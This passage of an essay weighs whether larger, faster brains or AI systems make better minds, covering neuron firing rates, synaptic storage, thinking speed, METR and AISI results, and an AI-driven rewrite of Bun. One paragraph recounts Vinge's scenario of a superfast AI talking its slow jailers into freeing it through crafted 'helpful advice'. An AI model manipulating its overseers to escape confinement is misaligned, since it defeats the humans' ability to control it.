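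Lennie's central estimate may be too low. He allotted 13 percent of the cortex's energy to spikes, whereas *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of the whole brain's energy goes to signalling, though it advises caution about them. If the cortex used that share of its energy for spikes, Lennie's method would give an average of 0.7 to 1 spike per neuron per second. AI Impacts also thinks the true average is unlikely to be much more than one. At that rate, at most about 2 percent of the cortex's neurons could be active at once. Particular areas can exceed this limit for a while, and Lennie estimated that between 1.6 and 4 percent of neurons are active in a visual cortex that is receiving strong input.

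For decades, electrode recordings missed the large majority of cells in the cortex, which hardly fire at all. An electrode lowered into the cortex should pass close enough to detect about 200 cells, but in 1968 the engineer David Robinson pointed out that researchers were lucky to find five. Those were the most active cells, which fire tens of times per second.

### Why quiet neurons are not wasted

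A brain represents information by which neurons fire and which stay silent. If all its neurons always fired at once, it would represent nothing, because it would have only one pattern. The useful question is therefore how many different patterns a brain can make and how much energy each one takes.

A group of 1,000 neurons can represent 1,000 things with very little activity if each thing has its own neuron. If any combination of neurons can be active, the group has 2^1000 patterns, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, but a typical pattern needs 500 active neurons. A *sparse code* is a compromise in which only a few neurons are active in each pattern. With exactly ten active at a time, the group still has about 2.6 × 10^23 patterns, and each needs only a fiftieth as much activity as a typical pattern of 500. That is more patterns than anyone could use in a lifetime, so there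 is little reason to use energy on more spikes.

The most efficient share of active neurons depends on how much more energy a firing neuron uses than a silent one. Lennie estimated that a neuron uses over 100 times as much energy to send a strong signal as to stay at rest, which makes it most efficient to have about 3 percent of neurons active. In a simulation in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, energy use was lowest with 30 to 40 percent active. The simulation assumed that signalling uses only about one to two times as much energy as the network's fixed consumption, which probably explains most of the difference. Even by that estimate, an efficient network would have most of its neurons silent at any moment.

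There is also evidence that the visual system uses a sparse code. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an artificial network to represent each image with few active units, and its units came to respond to edges much as neurons in the visual cortex do.

Some quiet neurons look like a reserve. When researchers trimmed a mouse's whisker, the part of its cortex that handles touch rewired to receive more input from the remaining whiskers, and it was the less active neurons that became more sensitive to them. Nautilus describes these neurons as a possible pool for learning and recovery. But even before they are needed for that, they receive signals from other cells, and their changing voltages contribute to brain waves, which may help control other neurons.

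### Does hard thinking use more of the brain?

Concentrating barely raises the brain's energy use, which suggests that it doesn't switch on parts of the brain that were otherwise idle. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar, who found that a brain working on a demanding task uses only 5 percent more energy than a resting one. Several decades earlier, Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues had first noticed how little difference mental work makes.

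This is partly because some neurons slow down as others speed up. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, used recordings from primates to calculate how much energy use in the cortex changes with noticing that an object is moving, that a vibration has changed or that a sequence of tones has separated into two streams. In each case the change was less than 6 percent, even in the area of cortex most involved. A change in sensory input can have a much larger effect. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to watching a rich, flickering display.

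So no large part of the brain is switched off when a person is at rest. It is less clear what the resting brain uses its energy for. The energy figures fit both the view that it is staying ready to think and the view that it is doing useful work. Lennie estimates that 38 percent of the cortex's energy keeps neurons and their supporting cells charged, which is more like staying ready than thinking. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault thinks the brain is always making predictions and plans, in which case much of its resting activity is useful work unrelated to the experimenter's task.

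### Ten bits per second

A brain receives far more information than a person acts on. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For each task, they worked out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

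An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at 10 bits per second. (An average typist manages 51 words a minute, which comes to about 4.)

Slow fingers might be to blame, so they also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder studied one for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. He therefore took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, although his hands had hardly any work to do. Their other estimates include these:

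| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | About 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The fastest of these is about ten times as fast as the slowest, so "10 bits per second" is a loose summary. But that difference is much smaller than the gap that interested Zheng and Meister. The six million cone cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second. Together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, around 100 million times more than the person acts on.

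They also compared the whole person with a single neuron. A spike carries about 2 bits, so a cortical neuron that fires a few times per second transmits roughly 10 bits per second, as much as the person does. At Lennie's average rate of 0.16 spikes per second, however, it would take about thirty neurons to transmit that much.

Zheng and Meister argued that a shortage of neurons cannot explain why people are so slow. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of how macaques make simple perceptual decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly steers, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has 5,000 times as many. Yet a guest at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and a chess grandmaster considers moves one by one.

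"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" suggests that people may be limited to one train of thought at a time because of how nervous systems evolved. The first nervous systems steered an animal towards food, and since an animal can only be in one place, it only had to make one such decision at a time. Human thought may have inherited that design, though according to the paper nobody has found what in the brain enforces the limit. If this explanation is right, extra neurons would not give a person extra trains of thought, because the limit comes from how the brain is organised. An artificial mind organised differently could avoid the limit, but that would be an advantage of its algorithms, even though they would need hardware to run on.

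Critics have mostly questioned what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that someone solving the cube makes only a few choices per second about what to turn next, but each choice sets off a long series of finely timed finger movements that the estimate doesn't count. Jiang adds that people might form plans faster than any behaviour reveals, and that nobody has measured whether they do.

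The result also depends on the unit. The same speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words, according to figures in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025).

Another objection is that people learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister replied by citing an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but they had only needed to learn that edges fell within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, which is about 2 bits. This is a good answer for simple visual statistics, but it is less persuasive for faces, voices and the sound of a language, where people pick up a lot of detail without trying to memorise it. The estimate is most reliable as a measure of how fast people make deliberate choices.

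### How much could a brain store?

Most neuroscientists think that lasting memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, so the usual estimate of the brain's storage multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. Thomas Bartol and colleagues published the best-known figure for bits per synapse in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). They looked in a tiny piece of rat brain for pairs of synapses that connected the same two cells and so had received the same signals. The synapses in each pair were almost identical in size. From the small differences between them, the team calculated that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is enough to store 4.7 bits. A later analysis from the same group put the figure between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

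If each synapse stores about 5 bits, 10^14 synapses could store 5 × 10^14 bits, which Zheng and Meister round to 50 terabytes. Other estimates are much lower. *Evolution of the human brain* gives 1.25 terabytes, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive.

The amount people actually retain seems to be far smaller. The figure of a billion bits (125 megabytes) that Bostrom cited comes from Thomas Landauer, a psychologist who had nothing to do with Landauer's principle. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he derived it from the rates at which people take material into long-term memory and lose it again, and from how much they would need to know to perform as they do. If he was right, the synapses could hold about 500,000 times as much as an adult remembers:

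5 × 10^14 bits ÷ 10^9 bits = 500,000

Zheng and Meister reached a smaller ratio because they calculated the most a person could learn. Someone who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes of inherited structure. That makes about 5 gigabytes in all, and the synapses could hold 10,000 times as much. Even if people learn several times faster, as the figures for reading might suggest, the ratio is still in the thousands.

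The 50 terabytes is the information needed to describe every synapse, assuming that every combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain, which is certainly false. Landauer's billion bits is the information that people can show they have retained. The two figures differ for the same reason that a video file is larger than a one-line description of what happens in it, so the gap does not mean that 99.99 percent of a brain's memory is empty.

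The strengths of synapses also determine how a person sees, moves and speaks, and memory tests don't measure much of this. A brain may need many synapses to store one fact, so that the memory survives when some of them are lost or when the person learns something new. Landauer speculated that the large surplus of hardware lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively. If so, the brain uses the surplus all the time, even though no particular memory is stored there.

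A minority of researchers doubt that synapses are the brain's main store of memory. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, Cook (2026) points out that most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae can learn to avoid a smell and still remember it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that the cell's genetic machinery stores memories instead. If he is right, the number of synapses is a poor measure of how much a brain can remember.

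### A comparison with language models

Researchers can measure how much a language model's hardware can hold and how much the model has retained. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models on random data. This data contains no patterns, so a model could reproduce it only by memorising it. As they added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

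This figure measures how much the models store in each parameter, whereas the 4.7 bits for a synapse measure how much it could store, since Bartol and colleagues counted the states a synapse can be in. The equivalent number for a parameter is the 16 or 32 bits that a computer typically uses to store it, and the models use about a fifth or a ninth of those bits. The fraction that the brain uses looks thousands of times smaller.

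The 3.6-bit figure also depends on what the model learns and how. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that memorised random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model that saw each fact in Wikidata, a large public database, 100 times would need around a trillion parameters to memorise them all.

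At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 280 million parameters could hold Landauer's billion bits. At 1 bit per parameter, it would need a billion parameters. Either would be a small model today. A brain has at least 100,000 times as many synapses as the larger model has parameters. This may be partly because people have to remember many things after encountering them once or twice rather than a thousand times. If brains, like models, store information less efficiently with fewer repetitions, then some of the apparent surplus of synapses is needed for learning quickly.

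Filling a memory is not obviously good either. Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, and found that the models memorised until their capacity was full. Only then did they begin to memorise less and generalise, relying more on patterns that also hold for new text. More storage would have let them memorise for longer.

### Living with part of the brain missing

People who lose a large part of the brain and still function well seem to offer the most direct evidence of spare capacity. The most dramatic cases are children whose surgeons remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) reports IQ scores from before and after surgery for 53 of the children. The score changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them, fell by more than that in 11, and improved in 8.

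Half a brain can do a surprising amount, but these results don't show that a healthy child could spare a hemisphere. The hemisphere that surgeons removed was diseased and causing constant seizures, and in many of the children it had probably been contributing little and disrupting the other one. The children's scores also tended to be well below average both before and after the operation, so a small change means that a child lost little more, not that half a brain is as good as a whole one.

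A comparison with healthy people is more informative. *With childhood hemispherectomy, one hemisphere can support—but is suboptimal for—word and face recognition* (2022), by Michael Granovetter and colleagues, tested how well 40 people who had lost one hemisphere in childhood recognised words and faces. Their accuracy on both tasks averaged above 80 percent whichever hemisphere remained, but they did significantly worse than the comparison group. Normally the left hemisphere does more of the word recognition and the right more of the face recognition. Granovetter and colleagues suggested that words and faces were competing for the same space in the remaining hemisphere. If so, the lost tissue had not been spare, because the remaining hemisphere did not have enough room to do both tasks as well.

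Recovery also depends on age. A young child's brain can rewire so that one hemisphere takes over much of the other's work, whereas an adult who loses the language areas in a stroke often has lasting difficulty with speech. Recovery in childhood is therefore evidence that developing tissue can take on many different functions, but weaker evidence that a mature brain has unused tissue.

*Brain of a White-Collar Worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007) describes the most famous case of missing brain tissue in an adult, a 44-year-old French civil servant. He went to hospital with a weak leg, and scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull and had pressed his brain into a thin layer around the edge. He was married with two children and held a job. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95 percent of people. The scans don't show how many neurons he had lost, because slowly accumulating fluid compresses tissue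 as well as destroying it. Doctors also tend to publish a case like this because the patient is doing so well, so it is very weak evidence of what usually happens, though it shows that such an outcome is possible.

### Was Deutsch right?

Deutsch was talking about memory space, and there he is probably right, though his example doesn't show it. His knowledge of the piano takes up room in his brain even when he isn't playing, just as a closed file takes up room on a disk. The example does show that a conversation needs only a small part of what a person knows. That helps his argument about the ape, because a mind could know much less than Deutsch does and still hold a conversation. The gap between Landauer's estimate and the number of synapses is better evidence that people don't fill their memories. Even if most of the extra capacity turns out to be needed for storing memories reliably and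 learning them quickly, there is little sign that adults run out of room.

His remark would be false if applied to brain tissue, since that is the ten-percent myth. It would be true of the neurons firing at one moment, but misleading, because a brain with many more active neurons would need far more energy and might not represent anything more. The missing-tissue cases give the remark only limited support, because a child can often manage with much less brain than usual but seems to perform worse as a result.

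The remark applies best to throughput. The brain's circuits can handle far more information than a person's deliberate choices express, and no one has explained why. Adding long-term storage would therefore do little to improve on the human mind. Expanding working memory is more promising, because people can hold only four or five chunks in mind at once and easily reach that limit.

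## Would the same mind be a better one if it ran faster?

Suppose a person's mind ran faster but kept the same knowledge, small working memory and single train of thought. Premise 3 of the hardware argument implies that it would become a better mind. Two thought experiments give very different impressions of whether this is right.

### The fast emulation and the fast dog

Bostrom imagined emulating one person's brain on fast hardware. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reprints, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed contain 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years, so the thesis is a reasonable estimate. At a million times human speed, the emulation does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom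 added that at the lower speed you could watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would really be about an hour and a quarter.)

Vinge used a similar example to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. If you were confined to a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could spend a year planning your next piece of "helpful advice" while 32 seconds passed for them, and eventually your advice would set you free. But Vinge called greater speed alone only "weak superhumanity". A dog's mind run at high speed might think for a thousand years without reaching any human insight, he wrote, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired it first.

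The two examples can both be right. The emulation can write a thesis in an afternoon because the person it copies could write one in four and a half years, but the dog couldn't write one however long it had. Speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do in the same time, and neither example gives us a reason to think that it adds abilities the mind lacks.

It can still be hard to say where one ability ends and another begins. A person who can't hold a long proof in mind can write down the first step, check it, and build on it a month later. Extra time lets someone who works this way solve harder problems, as well as more of the easy ones. A dog can't record its conclusions, so it couldn't use extra time this way. A human mind with a thousand years to think might do things no human has ever done, with no advantage except time. It would also need patience. Vinge guessed that a weakly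 superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although at a million times human speed, the mind would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years.

On a task that involves no waiting, doubling a mind's speed has the same effect as doubling the time it is allowed. Researchers can't speed up a brain, but they can give a person or a language model more time to think, so experiments on thinking time are evidence about speed.

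### Thinking and waiting

Most projects do involve waiting. Let *p* be the share of a project's duration that goes on thinking, and suppose that thinking becomes *S* times faster. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*S*)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with waiting in place of the work that processors can't share. Consider a ten-year project that consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, so that *p* is 0.9. If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to about eight hours. The year of waiting remains, and the project finishes about ten times sooner:

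1/(0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 9.99

If half the project is waiting, it finishes only about twice as fast:

1/(0.5 + 0.5/10,000) ≈ 2.00

| Share of thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

Most of the benefit of running faster comes from the first increases in speed. A digital mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would have a large advantage over one that thought 100 times faster on a project that is nearly all thought, but hardly any on a project that is half waiting.

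Mathematics is close to the first extreme. A proof needs no equipment, and a mathematician who can check each step by computer rarely has to wait for anyone else. Software is somewhere in the middle. Faster computers can shorten compiling and testing, but developers also have to wait for users to find the faults that the tests missed. Laboratory science is often closer to the other extreme. Faster computers don't make cells divide sooner, and a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks has to continue until enough patients have had heart attacks or avoided them.

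The formula assumes that a faster thinker would carry out the same plan, but it might choose its experiments more carefully and need fewer, or run more at once. It could also replace some experiments with calculation, which was a large part of why Vinge expected fast machines to change the world. He pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would extend this advantage.

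Simulations can replace experiments only where someone knows enough to build them. Engineers understand the physics of a bridge well enough to test most designs on a computer, but nobody can simulate a patient well enough to skip the drug trial. In fields like medicine, a fast mind would at first have to wait for experiments to supply the knowledge it lacked.

### Are quicker people more intelligent?

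People who do simple mental tasks quickly tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and the time people needed for the tasks was −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that speed predicts about 6 percent of the variation in intelligence scores.

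Intelligence is more strongly linked to reaction time when the task involves a choice. *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences* (Deary, Der and Ford, 2001) reports on tests of 900 Scottish people in their fifties. The correlation between intelligence and reaction time was −0.31 when people pressed a single button as soon as they saw a signal, and −0.49 when they had to pick the right one of four buttons.

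These correlations don't show that speed makes people intelligent, since good health or steady attention could improve both. On hard problems, the relationship can reverse. *Learning How Network Structure Shapes Decision-Making for Bio-Inspired Computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) simulated the brain networks of 650 people who had taken intelligence tests and had their brains scanned. The people with higher scores were quicker on easy problems but took longer on difficult ones. In the simulations, networks whose regions were less synchronised decided too early, while better synchronised ones kept information in working memory and combined more evidence before deciding.

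Perhaps the high scorers were more willing to persist with a hard problem while others guessed. Either way, the finding is about how much thinking a person does before answering, and it doesn't suggest that slow neurons are an advantage. The same thinking on faster hardware would reach the same answer sooner. But a mind that stops thinking too early would do so at any speed, and fixing that would require a different algorithm.

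### How fast are language models?

People usually speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. Silent reading is faster. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* and estimated a rate of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, about 4 words a second.

Large commercial language models commonly write between 50 and 200 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 40 to 150 words a second, or 15 to 60 times as fast as speech and 10 to 40 times as fast as reading. Some models exceed a thousand tokens a second on chips designed for fast inference. Many current models write out their working before they answer, so their writing speed is a fair measure of their thinking speed. These figures match the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei assumed in his description of powerful AI, but they fall well short of 10,000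 times.

Words per second don't measure how much a mind achieves per second. A model may write pages of steps that an expert would skip, and an expert may see a solution without putting it into words.

### What does more thinking time buy?

The best current evidence comes from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers let AI agents use increasing numbers of tokens on each task and recorded how often they succeeded. A faster machine gets through more tokens in an hour, so the results also indicate how much a given increase in speed would raise the agents' success rate.

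On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. On mathematical and academic questions, raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22 percent. In AISI's own collection of hacking tasks, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget of less than 30 million tokens completed a larger exercise, which involved breaking into a simulated network and would take an expert about 20 hours. So extra time can let the same model succeed at a task it would otherwise be certain to fail, though the example of the dog might suggest otherwise.

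But the number of tokens needed for each further gain rises steeply. On hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same amount to the success rate. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster could double its tokens about 13 times without taking any longer. If the pattern held for every doubling, its success rate would rise in 13 equal steps, and the last step would take over 4,000 times as many extra tokens as the first.

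Extra time also helped better models more. For each model, AISI estimated the length of hacking task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. With 20 times as many tokens, a weaker recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a gain of little more than 3 hours, while the best models gained 12, going from about 2 hours to 14. The weaker model with more tokens still outperformed the best models with fewer, so time can make up for some lack of quality.

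On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to AISI, this is because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work. An agent can run a program, see it crash and try something else, but a model giving medical advice gets no such signal. If it has misunderstood the patient's problem, thinking longer may only elaborate the misunderstanding.

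### People and AI systems with equal time

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave human experts and AI agents the same number of hours to work on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but their scores improved less with each additional hour.

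Those agents are long out of date. METR now mainly reports a *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish much sooner. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR (2026) reports that by January 2026 even its expanded set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do.

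METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

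So the rapid flattening that METR saw in 2024 was a weakness of those agents, not a permanent feature of AI. However, a horizon is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

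The comparison also depends on how well the human testers did. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's testers would do equally well. The answer can be the 444 billion minutes in the title, but it drops to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated testers would have done twice as well on the longest tasks. The post's estimate of when AI would reach human level moved only from early to late 2026.

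METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster with the help of one of two AI models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better model helped them as much as working 1.8 times faster would have.

Models do less well on work that is hard to check. In one of METR's new tasks they had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This fits with Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee, which Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2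 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

METR's ratings for evaluation design rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but the higher rating went to newer models. Finding out how much of the improvement could have come from speed would require a different experiment, in which the older models were given far more time.

### Errors in long runs

A fast mind can take many steps, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, never notices, and any mistake ruins the result. It will complete 100 steps correctly 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 steps only about 0.004 percent of the time. Running faster only makes it fail sooner. But if the agent catches and repairs 99 percent of its mistakes, it will complete 1,000 steps correctly about 90 percent of the time. Real errors vary in how much harm they do,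 but the calculation shows why checking can matter more than speed.

In 2025, the main weakness of AI agents seemed to be carrying out long sequences of actions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggled with this more than they lacked the skills for single steps. Newer agents could complete longer tasks in 2026, which suggests that they make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them.

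Repeated attempts help less when a mind makes the same mistake every time. An agent with an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. But if it fails because it has misunderstood the question, all ten attempts may fail for the same reason. It may also approve its own wrong answer, since it checks the answer against the same misunderstanding.

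### Porting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026, a software project showed both how much speed can be worth and how much else it takes. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.)

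The time saved was worth more than a year of salaries, because Sumner would not have started a slower rewrite. During a long rewrite, other programmers keep adding features to the old version, and the new version has to catch up. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years this way. The alternative is to stop improving the product until the rewrite is finished. Sumner would not accept a year-long pause, so without AI he would have kept the old code and continued fixing its bugs one by one.

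The agents also had unusually favourable conditions. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and they made more than a million checks on each operating system. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to look for reasons the code was wrong. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

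Within two minutes of the full run starting, agents began to interfere with each other's files, and Sumner banned the commands responsible. Waiting was also a problem, so Sumner banned slow commands too, including the one that compiles Rust. For a while, the agents wrote up to 1,300 lines of code a minute without finding out whether any of it worked, and they had to fix the errors afterwards.

The finished version had 19 known regressions (faults that were not in the old version), which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while the Rust equivalent leaves that code out of the released product. One such check contained a step needed to update web pages as a developer edits them. The step worked in test versions but was missing from the release,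 and neither the reviewers nor the million checks had caught the problem.

Sumner's figures also make it possible to estimate where the speed came from. About 64 agents running at once wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 11 per second each. That average is close to the ten per second that Cannell estimated for human thought, and it is this low because the agents spent much of their time reading code and running tests. If all 64 worked around the clock, they put in nearly 17,000 hours, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers in a year, so each agent achieved about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have. If only 20 were running on average, an agent and an engineer would have achieved about the same per hour, and the port's speed would still have come mostly from the number of agents and their working through the night.

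## Do larger brains and larger networks make better minds?

A faster chip speeds up a mind without otherwise changing it, but a larger brain or network is a different mind. New neurons or parameters contribute nothing until they are connected and have learned something, so a larger mind has to grow up or train from the start. That makes it hard to test whether enlarging a given mind would improve it. The closest evidence comes from comparing brains of different sizes and training networks of different sizes.

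### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between IQ and brain volume. Volume therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores (0.24 squared), the same share that Sheppard and Vernon found for speed on simple mental tasks.

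IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a person's brain is one standard deviation larger than average, which makes it larger than about 84 percent of brains, the best guess is that their IQ is 3.6 points above average. That guess will usually be poor, because scores among people with identical brain volumes would still have a standard deviation of about 14.6 points.

The estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence has shrunk as evidence has accumulated. The first study to scan healthy men found 0.51, and the first meta-analysis, in 2005, found 0.33. A larger one by Pietschnig and colleagues in 2015 found 0.24. Two other researchers then reanalysed about a fifth of that data and got 0.31, which they thought would rise to about 0.40 with the best intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis in many defensible ways. The results ranged from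 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable ones were 0.26 or lower. The team also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the average.

A single large sample avoids some of these problems. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a study of 13,608 people in which Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for 3.6 percent of the variance. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives 0.276, or 7.6 percent, for 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a British health research project. Differences in the tests may explain much of the gap, because better tests tend to produce higher correlations.

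Part of the relationship between brain size and intelligence may be causal. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) identified genes that affect both brain volume and intelligence. Those genes might raise intelligence by enlarging the brain, or they might affect each separately. Brain volume can also differ without much effect on intelligence. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

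### Counting neurons in other species

Human brains don't vary much in size, so comparisons between species might reveal more. Total brain mass is no use for ranking species by cognitive ability, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. Biologists long preferred the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Humans score about 7, more than any other species. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive abilities.

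The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the number of neurons matters more than either measure. To count neurons, she and her colleagues break brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that came from neurons, and count those nuclei in small samples. Most of the figures below come from this method.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
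|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 33 billion | 8 to 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | About 3,600 g | Unknown | 37 billion, or about 3 billion |

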